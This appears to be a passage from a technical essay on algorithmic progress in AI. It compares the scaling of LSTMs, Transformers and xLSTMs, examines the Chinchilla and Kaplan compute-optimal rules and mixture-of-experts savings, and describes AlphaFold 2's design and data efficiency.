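The gain of 77 extrapolates the published fits far beyond the experiment. It compares an early-style Transformer trained with about 2×10^18 FLOP to an LSTM trained with about 1.5×10^20 FLOP, roughly 1,500 times the compute of the largest LSTM in the study. The gain of 29 also appears to need some extrapolation, because the fitted LSTM curve reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 only at nearly 10^18 FLOP. The gain of 7.9 requires extrapolating to lower compute, because both curves reach a reducible loss of 3.4 below the range used for the fits. Individual training runs give 5.9 instead.

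Small changes in slope have a large effect over such distances. The statistical uncertainty in the LSTM's exponent is only 0.001, but this reflects only how closely the points follow a line, and better settings might have produced a different line. If the LSTM's loss at 10^17 FLOP stayed the same but the gap between its exponent and the modern Transformer's were a quarter larger than measured, the 77 would become about 170. If the gap were a quarter smaller, it would become about 40.

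Gundlach and colleagues ran a similar check on their estimate of total progress up to 2023, which depends heavily on this comparison. With the LSTM's loss held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, around a central value of 3,360. The abstract of their conference version gives 6,930, about twice the central value. The gain grows with compute in all these variants, but its size is less certain.

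The choice of irreducible loss matters less. Values from 1.6 to 2.2 barely changed the conclusions, and estimating the value by fitting gave about 1.9 for the LSTM as well. But the LSTMs never got close to that loss, so the fit cannot rule out a plateau further along the curve.

Tuning is a more serious concern because Transformers have benefited from years of work on how to scale them, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings with similarly large effects may remain undiscovered.

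The length of the sequences could bias the comparison either way. Following an established recipe, the team sent the LSTM's gradients back through at most 32 tokens, while the Transformer could learn from all 128, which may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. But 128 tokens is a short context, and Kaplan and colleagues found LSTMs weakest late in long contexts, so a test on longer texts might show a larger gap.

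The most important objection to the experiment is that the Transformers became deeper as they became wider, from 2 layers at a width of 32 to 16 layers at a width of 256, whereas the LSTMs had one layer at every width. The largest LSTM had a width of 384 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters were in the table that represents the tokens. The recurrent layer had only about 1.2 million.

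Gundlach and colleagues had good reasons to use a single-layer LSTM. Earlier work had found single-layer LSTMs competitive at about 10 million parameters, and in their own tests a two-layer LSTM did worse at every size and had a lower scaling exponent. But plain image classifiers also got worse with depth until residual connections made extra layers useful, and GNMT needed residual connections to stack eight LSTM layers. The two-layer result therefore does not show how a deep LSTM with residual connections and careful normalisation would scale.

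### Does architecture usually change the slope?

Other studies have found that architecture has little effect on slope. Hestness and colleagues (2017) measured error against the amount of training data in several fields, including translation and language modelling. Better models had lower error at every dataset size, but the exponents were about the same. Bansal and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for translation, in a comparison that included a hybrid of a Transformer and an LSTM. However, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs in modelling speech.

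These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because Hestness and Bansal and their colleagues varied data, while Gundlach and colleagues varied compute. If loss falls with parameters at an exponent α and with data at an exponent β, then a developer who balances the two well gets a compute exponent of

αβ/(α + β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the compute exponent is 0.154. If an architecture made poorer use of extra parameters and α fell by half to 0.17, the compute exponent would drop to 0.106. An experiment that varied only the data would still show the same β, and therefore the same slope. Nobody has shown that LSTMs differ from Transformers in this way, but the possibility means that a constant data exponent does not rule out a difference in compute exponents.

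The training text also affects the slope of the scaling law. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained Transformers on text generated by a series of increasingly simple language models, and the scaling exponents changed steadily along the series. A comparison of architectures therefore needs identical text, which Gundlach and colleagues used. Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced several standard scaling results with two-layer Transformers and a context of 100 tokens, which is some evidence that small experiments can be informative.

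### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Recent recurrent designs make it harder to attribute the Transformer's success to attention. The xLSTM, which a group including Hochreiter introduced in 2024, replaces the LSTM's list of memory values with a matrix. In the version used for large models, and leaving out a normalising term, the update is

M_t = f_t·M_{t−1} + i_t·v_t·k_tᵀ

and the layer reads from the memory by multiplying M_t by a query q_t. As in attention, each token has a query, a key and a value. With keys and values of length 128, the memory holds 16,384 numbers instead of 128. The gates depend on the current layer's input and not on the previous output, so the network can process many positions of a training text at once. The state still has a fixed size, and the cost rises in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

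Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared this design with Transformers modelled on Meta's Llama 2 in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using 2.8×10^18 to 8.5×10^22 FLOP and mostly sequences of 8,192 tokens. The xLSTM had a lower loss at every level of compute they tested. Their largest runs used several hundred thousand times as much compute as the largest in Gundlach and colleagues' study, so the results for this recurrent network don't have to be extrapolated from tiny models.

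Beck and colleagues attribute the result mostly to the xLSTM using less compute to pass information between tokens, which allowed it to have more parameters. For a given compute budget, the best xLSTM was larger than the best Transformer and trained on a similar number of tokens. When they plotted loss against model size, the best models of both kinds fell close to a single line, so a parameter contributed about as much to performance in either design.

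If that is right, the size of the advantage should depend on the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, comparing tokens adds a fraction n/(12·d) to the rest of a Transformer's computation:

| Context length | Extra cost at width 1,024 | Extra cost at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2,048 tokens | 17% | 4% |
| 8,192 tokens | 67% | 17% |
| 16,384 tokens | 133% | 33% |

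Attention adds almost no compute in Gundlach and colleagues' setting, but it adds a lot in a narrow model with the 8,192-token context that Beck and colleagues used. Beck and colleagues also tested contexts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, and the results fit this explanation. As the context grew, the best Transformer for a given compute budget became much smaller, while the best xLSTM shrank only slightly.

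The xLSTM is also faster in use. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, it produced its first token in 30 to 50 per cent less time than a Transformer of the same size. After that, its time per token did not depend on the prompt's length, whereas the Transformer slowed down as it had more earlier tokens to process.

This comparison warrants caution. Three of the five researchers work at NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM code, and they trained both kinds of network with a recipe derived from one for the xLSTM. They used ordinary dense Transformers and measured only loss, not performance on practical tasks. Average loss can hide a weakness in recall because nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. A fixed-size state has to discard information as a text gets longer, so a model with a good average loss may still fail to retrieve one name or number from many pages back.

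That weakness is the main reason for hybrid models, which combine both kinds of layer. State-space models such as Mamba also carry information forward in a fixed-size state and train in parallel. Beck and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2024), who found that designs of this general type scaled about as well as Transformers, and Poli and colleagues (2024), who found that hybrids did better than Transformers. Two hybrids from large developers, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (both 2025), use attention in one layer out of four and a fixed-size state in the other three.

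### Attention or the design around it

These comparisons suggest that attention was a good way to get the Transformer's advantage, but not the only way. GNMT had attention and still needed nine times the compute. The xLSTM has no attention in the usual sense, yet its loss is at least as low as a Transformer's. Unlike the LSTM of 2012, the xLSTM and the Transformer both have a deep stack of residual layers, with a separate feed-forward network after each exchange of information between tokens, and both can run that exchange in parallel. Both also look up information by matching queries to keys.

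Neither study tested a classic LSTM layer inside a modern network. Beck and colleagues changed how tokens exchange information and kept most of the network the same, but they did not include the classic LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues did include it, but they also changed nearly everything around it. If a classic LSTM layer in a deep residual network scaled almost as steeply as a Transformer, the surrounding design would explain most of the change in slope. If its scaling exponent stayed near 0.067, the more likely cause would be the fixed-size state or the way the LSTM updates it.

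The distinction matters less for the history of language models, because developers in 2017 could not choose an xLSTM. The Transformer was the first design to combine these features in a form that scaled well, so the LSTM is a fair reference algorithm for measuring what the Transformer contributed at the time. The LSTM is a poor reference for estimating the effect of giving up attention today, because the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the xLSTM is below 1 at the context lengths that Beck and colleagues tested.

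## Model size, the Chinchilla rule and mixture-of-experts

Two changes since the Transformer altered the relation between parameters and compute while keeping most of its design. The Chinchilla rule, from 2022, led developers to train smaller models on more text for a given compute budget. Mixture-of-experts lets a model have many more parameters than it uses on any one token. Both can save compute, and several studies find that they save more at larger budgets, so they are hard to classify as either performance gains or scaling enablement.

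### Splitting a budget between parameters and text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. With its constants left as letters, their formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. Since C ≈ 6ND, a fixed budget leaves D = C/(6N) tokens for a model of size N, and the loss depends on N alone:

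L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger model shrinks the second term but leaves less compute for text, which increases the third. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At that point, 1 per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1 per cent more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

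where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both N and D grow with the square root of compute. With the fitted values of about 0.339 and 0.285, parameters grow as C^0.46 and tokens as C^0.54. Two more direct methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for parameters. One of these methods trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets and noted which size had the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and the usual rule of thumb is now 20 tokens per parameter.

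In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much text. The Chinchilla rule, which scales both equally, increases each about 3.2 times. For a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's exponents give a model 155 times larger and 6.5 times as much text, while the Chinchilla rule increases both 32 times.

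### Gopher and Chinchilla

Most large models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of that size, trained on over four times as much text, would outperform it with the same training compute, about 5.8×10^23 FLOP. They trained Chinchilla to test this. The predicted losses in the table come from their fitted formula.

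| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Predicted loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Predicted loss from limited training | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |

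More than four fifths of Gopher's predicted reducible loss came from too little training. By the same formula, a run with the best split of compute between model size and amount of training could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute.

Other differences between Chinchilla and Gopher complicate the comparison. Chinchilla used AdamW instead of Adam, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mixture of the same text sources. It was also trained on more text, which made its training data more likely to include some test material. But Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in only four, and such small changes seem unlikely to explain that much improvement.

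The formula's constants are less certain than the direction of the result. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted them to a partial reconstruction of the original data. For Gopher's budget, the original constants imply an optimal model with 40 billion parameters and about 59 tokens per parameter. The refitted constants imply 72 billion parameters and about 18 tokens per parameter, which is much closer to Chinchilla. They also reduce the possible saving over Gopher from about fourfold to twofold. The formula's shape can also be improved. On one collection of training runs, the formula in *Skaling* (2026) extrapolates to larger models with about two thirds less error.

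### Why Kaplan's estimate was off

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, because Kaplan and colleagues had not matched its decay to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected the method one step at a time. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, and the results on a second collection were similar.

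| Method | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Counting the cost of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Leaving out the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, understated the compute used by the larger models by about 10 per cent and that used by the smallest by about 90 per cent. This made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it really did.

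The warm-up at a low learning rate lasted 1.57 billion tokens in every run. For small models, that was about as much text as the best split would have used in total, so they needed extra text to get past the warm-up. Kaplan's batches of about 524,000 tokens were also too large for small models, which trained for only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the batch problem and lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73 to allow for it. Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann had offered as the explanation, made little difference.

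Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the error to Kaplan and colleagues' decision not to count embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and, in some models, the positions in the text. They estimated that a model with N other parameters has about 47,491·N^(1/3) embedding parameters. Embeddings therefore add almost 5 million parameters to a model with 1 million others, but only 47 million to a model with 1 billion. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan used and, leaving out the embeddings, got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

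In Porian and colleagues' much larger experiments, counting the last layer closed less than half the gap. The two results are compatible because Pearce and Song had already chosen the best learning rate for each model size. These errors all shrink as models grow, so an experiment at larger scale would have mostly avoided them.

### A correction worth more at larger budgets

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the correction saves. They assumed Hoffmann's fitted formula was correct, calculated the loss from Kaplan's split at each compute budget, and then found how much compute the best split needs to reach the same loss. Their formulas give the following figures.

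| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's split: parameters, tokens | Best split: parameters, tokens | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 9 million, 1.8 billion | 28 million, 0.6 billion | 1.5 |
| 10^19 | 270 million, 6.2 billion | 230 million, 7.3 billion | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion, 22 billion | 1.8 billion, 91 billion | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion, 40 billion | 5.2 billion, 320 billion | 3.4 |
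| 10^23 | 220 billion, 75 billion | 15 billion, 1.1 trillion | 7.3 |

The two splits coincide at about 6×10^18 FLOP, within the range of Kaplan's experiments. Near the best split, the loss barely depends on model size. A model twice the best size wastes about 14 per cent of its compute, and one ten times the best size wastes about three quarters. A wrong exponent therefore wastes almost no compute near the scale of the experiments that produced it, but a great deal at much larger scales.

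At large budgets, the correction also makes the reducible loss fall faster as compute grows. Under Kaplan's split, tokens grow only as C^0.27, so the part of the loss due to limited training falls as C^(−0.076). With the best split, the whole reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154), about twice as fast. Above roughly 10^23 FLOP, the compute saving grows approximately as C^0.51.

At 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues associate with 2023, the saving from replacing Kaplan's rule with Chinchilla's is 3.7-fold. They warn that this assumes developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards, though it is unclear what many of them did. Kaplan's rule would have given Gopher, for example, about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, so its designers had already moved well towards Chinchilla's split. At Gopher's budget, the calculated saving is about 14-fold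 over Kaplan's rule, but about fourfold over Gopher itself. With the refitted constants, the 3.7-fold saving falls to about 2.3-fold.

### Why developers train past the Chinchilla point

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. Many developers use far more to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

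Training Chinchilla took 5.9×10^23 FLOP, and using it takes about 140 billion operations, or two per parameter, for each token it processes or generates. According to the refitted formula, a model with half as many parameters could reach the same loss if it trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, or about 100 per parameter. Its training would take 7.7×10^23 FLOP, 30 per cent more than Chinchilla's, but it would use half as much compute per token after training. The smaller model's total compute, including training, would fall below Chinchilla's after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use and be about a quarter lower after 10 trillion.

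Training a smaller model on more data than Chinchilla's ratio gives counts as a loss of efficiency if the compute-equivalent gain includes only training compute. For a popular product, it saves compute overall because a smaller model takes less compute to run. A developer who expects little use is better off staying closer to Chinchilla's ratio.

### Routing tokens to experts

In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, each layer uses all its parameters to process every token. Most of these parameters are in the feed-forward networks that follow attention. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces a feed-forward network with a router and many feed-forward networks of the same size or smaller, called experts. For each token, the router scores every expert and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer adds their outputs, weighted by the scores.

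A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are those that a given token uses. Training compute depends mainly on the active parameters, so a developer can add experts without adding much computation. If the router spreads tokens too unevenly, some experts will get too little training, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) built Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token. It does about as much computation per token as a dense model with 0.85 billion parameters, but it needs memory for all 17.5 billion.

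### Four estimates of the gain

Researchers agree that MoE models can save training compute, but their estimates of the saving differ by more than a factor of ten.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) studied models with up to hundreds of experts and hundreds of billions of parameters. In its fitted formula, the benefit of adding experts shrinks as the underlying model grows. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) notes that this formula predicts dense models will do better above about a trillion parameters, but concludes that MoE models are more efficient at every budget and that their advantage grows with scale.

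| Study | Compute saving over a dense model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | shrinks as models grow | fitted curves, with 130 billion training tokens throughout |
| Gundlach and colleagues | at most 2, at every scale | reading of earlier comparisons |
| Tian and colleagues | over 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and growing | fitted curves and a pair of models trained on a trillion tokens each |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 at 10^20 FLOP, over 40 above 10^25 | fitted curves |

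Training length explains much of the conflict between the first and last rows. Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens. Extra experts mainly reduce the loss due to limited size, which becomes a smaller share of the reducible loss as the model grows and the amount of text stays fixed. By Hoffmann's formula for dense models, that share is 53 per cent at 1 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens, but only 10 per cent at 1 trillion parameters. A design that removed a third of the loss due to limited size at both scales would therefore cut the reducible loss by 18 per cent in the smaller model and 3 per cent in the larger, so its benefit would appear to fade even though it worked equally well in both.

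A fixed amount of text also limits MoE models more than dense ones, because MoE models need more text for the same compute. At 10^22 FLOP, the formulas that Tian and colleagues fitted give an optimum of about 320 billion tokens for an MoE model and 180 billion for a dense one.

The number and size of the experts also matter. Tian and colleagues kept the computation per token constant and varied the share of experts that each token uses from 100 per cent down to 0.8 per cent. The loss was lowest at 0.8 per cent for every compute budget from 10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOP. They cite DeepSeekMoE, which uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. It performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters, with about 2.5 times less computation. Ling-mini-beta uses a much smaller share of its parameters and needs about seven times less computation than a comparable dense model.

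Krajewski and colleagues made further gains by splitting each expert into smaller ones and sending each token to more of them, which gives the router finer choices. In their fit, the best expert size shrinks as the compute budget grows. But Tian and colleagues found that the best size hardly changed with compute, and that smaller or larger experts gave higher loss. Routing can also take too much time when experts are very small. In one comparison by training time, Krajewski and colleagues found that splitting each expert into eight worked better than splitting it into 16.

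Gundlach and colleagues chose the flat twofold figure as a cautious upper estimate based on earlier studies, rather than measuring it themselves. One of those studies found slightly less than a twofold gain and another found substantially less. The team set aside a report of larger gains because it did not hold compute equal, and excluded newer ways of scaling the number of experts because these fell outside the period studied. The figure may suit the MoE designs of the early 2020s, but it is probably too low for recent ones.

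The sevenfold figure has the most direct support. Tian and colleagues trained an MoE model, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model finished with a lower loss and slightly better test results, while the dense model needed about seven times as much compute. However, this is a single comparison by a company team developing its own MoE models.

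The larger figures depend more on extrapolation. Krajewski and colleagues' largest MoE model had 3.7 billion parameters in total and about 85 million active, so even their longest training length, 130 billion tokens, would have taken less than 10^20 FLOP. A 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP means that a dense model needs 2×10^21 FLOP to match the MoE model, well beyond the compute of that run. The 40-fold saving is for an MoE budget another five orders of magnitude larger. Their fit also sets the irreducible loss at 0.47, far below the 1.68 to 2.01 that other groups found, and predicts a loss of 1.37 at 5×10^25 FLOP. Text and tokenizers differ between studies, but if the true irreducible loss is anywhere near the other estimates, the curves must flatten long before that budget.

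### Counting memory as well as compute

None of the large savings comes from comparing models with the same total number of parameters. Ling-mini-beta has 2.9 times as many parameters as the dense model it beat. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 35 gigabytes, compared with 12 for the dense model.

The difference is larger in Krajewski and colleagues' results because their MoE layers have 64 times as many parameters as ordinary feed-forward layers. At 1.9×10^20 FLOP, their best MoE model has a billion active parameters and about 43 billion in total. According to their fitted curve for dense models, a dense model with 3.7 billion parameters could match it with roughly 20 times the compute. The MoE model therefore saves about 95 per cent of the training compute but needs more than ten times the memory.

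If an MoE model and a dense model have the same total parameters and training text, the MoE model's advantage should disappear. Krajewski and colleagues assume that an MoE model is unlikely to beat a dense one of the same total size, which uses all its parameters on every token. But the dense model would also need many times more compute. If total parameters and compute are equal instead, the MoE model can train on much more text, and either model could perform better. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) argues that MoE models can be memory-efficient too.

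A single scaling law for mixture-of-experts models has to include at least total parameters, active parameters, the amount of training text and expert size. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier scaling laws, none of which includes all four.

### Performance gain or scaling enablement?

The value of the Chinchilla rule depends on how developers would otherwise have split their compute budgets between model size and training data, since the rule changes neither the network nor the optimiser. For a developer who already tested several splits at each budget, it saves only the compute used for those tests. Relative to Kaplan's rule, it is scaling enablement, because it saves almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP but makes the loss curve steeper at large budgets.

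Relative to training every model on 300 billion tokens, the gain may have no finite value. With Hoffmann's original constants, the predicted loss of a model trained on that many tokens could not fall below 1.941, however many parameters it had, while Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.937. The margin is tiny, and with the refitted constants a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla, using almost seven times its compute. With either set of constants, a developer who kept to 300 billion tokens would have got less and less from additional compute.

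Mixture-of-experts is a performance gain if the saving is twofold at every scale, and partly scaling enablement if the saving grows. Even on Krajewski and colleagues' figures, the saving grows slowly, from 20-fold to 40-fold over a 100,000-fold increase in compute. That is growth of about C^0.06, compared with C^0.28 for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Most of the benefit is already there at 10^20 FLOP, so mixture-of-experts looks more like a large performance gain that increases slightly with scale. It may be no gain for a developer short of memory instead of compute.

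## AlphaFold 2 and protein structure prediction

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a scientific contest in 2020, is a leading example of a new-task gain, whereas the Chinchilla rule and mixture-of-experts made language models better at a task they could already do. AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins accurately enough to replace many laboratory experiments, and it took far less compute to train than the largest language models of the time.

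### The task and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports that experimenters had found the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Structure prediction means computing the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence.

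Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods in CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, so they cannot train on the answers, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy rose slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and methods still could not accurately predict the structures of difficult proteins.

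CASP's main score, GDT-TS, measures how closely a predicted structure matches the real one when the two are laid over each other. It is the average of four percentages: the shares of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

A second score, lDDT, does not require overlaying the predicted structure on the real one. It takes every pair of atoms within 15 Å of each other in the real structure and checks whether the predicted distance between them is right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. A distance that is wrong by 0.8 Å is within three of the four thresholds, so it scores 0.75. The lDDT is the average score over all pairs. A version called lDDT-Cα uses only one atom per amino acid.

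The best system in 2018 was DeepMind's first AlphaFold. It used an image-recognition type of neural network to predict distances between amino acids, and a separate program turned the distances into a structure. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold scored 52.8 on the hardest proteins, while the next group scored 36.6. Each score is the sum of how far a group's predictions were above the average entry.

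AlphaFold 2 was a completely different model from the first AlphaFold, and its lead in 2020 was much larger. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that its total score was 244.0, against 92.1 for the runner-up. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. In a later test on 70 of the 2020 proteins, AlphaFold 2 had a median lDDT-Cα of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for the first AlphaFold on the 2018 proteins.

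Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 Google TPU v3 cores for about 11 days. At a peak speed of roughly 6×10^13 operations per second per core, the run used at most about 7×10^21 FLOP. DeepMind's language model Gopher took about 80 times as much. The team trained five final models, plus an earlier one to produce extra training data, but even six full runs would use less than a tenth of Gopher's compute.

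### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for the sequences of related proteins in other organisms. It lines them up in a table with one row per sequence and one column per position. Positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, because if a mutation makes one amino acid larger, the protein may keep its shape only if the amino acid pressed against it becomes smaller. AlphaFold 2 can also use the known structures of similar proteins.

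A second table describes how each pair of positions relates in space, with one entry per pair. For a protein with 256 amino acids, it has 65,536 entries. A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, refines both tables together, largely through attention. It uses columns that vary together in the first table to update the matching entry in the second, and it uses the second table to influence which positions attend to each other in the first.

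The entries for pairs have to be consistent with one another. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 Å apart. AlphaFold 2 encourages this consistency with triangle updates, which adjust the entry for positions i and j using the entries that link each of them to every third position k. Without its scaling steps, one such update is

z_ij ← z_ij + Σ_k a_ik·b_jk

where z is the table of pairs, and a and b are learned transformations of it. The update covers every combination of three positions, about 17 million for 256 amino acids, which makes it expensive. Another kind of triangle update uses attention. Jumper and colleagues found that either kind alone was enough for high accuracy, though the two together did better.

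The structure module then builds the three-dimensional shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with its own position and rotation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them in several steps. Neighbouring pieces do not have to stay joined during this process, so the module can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest of the chain. A penalty during the last stage of training discourages breaks in the chain, and a physics program repairs any that remain.

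AlphaFold 2 also feeds its output back through the whole network three times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. Recycling markedly improved accuracy with little extra training time. The network found the final structure of one easy protein within the first few layers, but it kept rearranging the structure of a difficult coronavirus protein until nearly the last layer.

The team also trained the network on its own confident predictions. They used a first version, trained on experimental structures, to predict the structures of about 356,000 other sequences, and discarded the less certain results. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from the remaining predictions and one quarter from experiments. The new network was given fewer related sequences for each protein than the first had been, so it could not easily reproduce the earlier predictions.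 It was considerably more accurate than the first network.

### What the ablations found

Jumper and colleagues removed components of AlphaFold 2 one at a time and found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. Such tests can be misleading, as the results for the sequence databases show. Leaving out one large database lowered the average GDT by 0.4 points and leaving out another lowered it by 0.7, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1, because each had largely made up for the loss of the other.

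Results for individual proteins also varied widely around the average. Most scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than 100 added little.

### Training on a fraction of the data

DeepMind released the trained model but not the code for training it. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the system and trained it from scratch. Their version had an average lDDT-Cα of 0.911 on a set of recent proteins, compared with 0.913 for the original. Full training took about 50,000 GPU-hours, but the model reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in the first 1,500. The team could therefore do many short training runs with less data.

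| Experimental structures used | Share of the full set | lDDT-Cα in short runs |
|---|---|---|
| about 132,000 | 100% | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 7.6% | over 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.76% | 0.64 |

The runs on 10,000 and 1,000 structures were at a slight disadvantage because they were shorter than the full-data run and did not use the network's own predictions as extra data.

Removing families of shapes from the training data reduced accuracy more than removing structures at random. A model trained on 5 per cent of the known fold types, about 2,000 proteins, scored 0.57. But models trained almost entirely on helices or almost entirely on sheets, the two main building blocks of proteins, still scored 0.69 and 0.71 on ordinary proteins. Ahdritz and colleagues infer that the network learns mostly from local patterns instead of memorising complete shapes.

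They also conclude that AlphaFold 2 is 100 times more data-efficient than the first AlphaFold, which trained on over 100,000 proteins and scored 0.62 in the 2018 CASP contest. The 100-fold estimate is shaky because the two scores come from different proteins. The model trained on 1,000 structures scored 0.64 on CAMEO, a continuous test on newly published structures, which is often easier than CASP. ESMFold, another prediction system, averages 0.87 on one CAMEO set and 0.73 on the 2020 CASP proteins. The model trained on 1,000 structures might therefore have scored well below 0.62 in the 2018 contest.

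The reduced training sets contained fewer structures, but the model still received full sets of related sequences, which contain a good deal of structural information. Ahdritz and colleagues caution that nobody has demonstrated the design on problems that lack this evolutionary information.

### In what sense the task was new

People had predicted protein structures for decades before 2020. They could copy much of a protein's structure from a closely related protein whose structure was known, but simulating the physical forces worked poorly even for proteins of moderate size. AlphaFold 2 therefore counts as achieving a new task only if the task is defined to require a certain level of accuracy.

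Whether AlphaFold 2 improved an existing ability or introduced a new one in 2020 depends on how accurate a prediction must be to count as a success. Both AlphaFold 2 and its closest rival predicted more than half the proteins with a backbone error below 3 Å, so by that standard AlphaFold 2 improved an existing ability. Only AlphaFold 2 succeeded on more than half when the limit was 1 Å.

The stricter threshold is more sensible for many purposes. A rough model may be enough to recognise which family a protein belongs to, but an error of two atom widths can misplace the parts that bind a drug. Experimental accuracy is also a natural threshold, because a prediction that matches an experiment can replace it. Jumper and colleagues judged AlphaFold 2 competitive with experimental structures in a majority of cases. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) describes it as the first practical way to predict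 the vast majority of protein structures accurately from sequence.

Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of experiments had determined structures covering 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins. They quickly extended this coverage by running AlphaFold 2 on almost all human proteins. Such bulk predictions are useful partly because the model estimates its accuracy for each amino acid, so biologists can ignore parts with low estimated accuracy.

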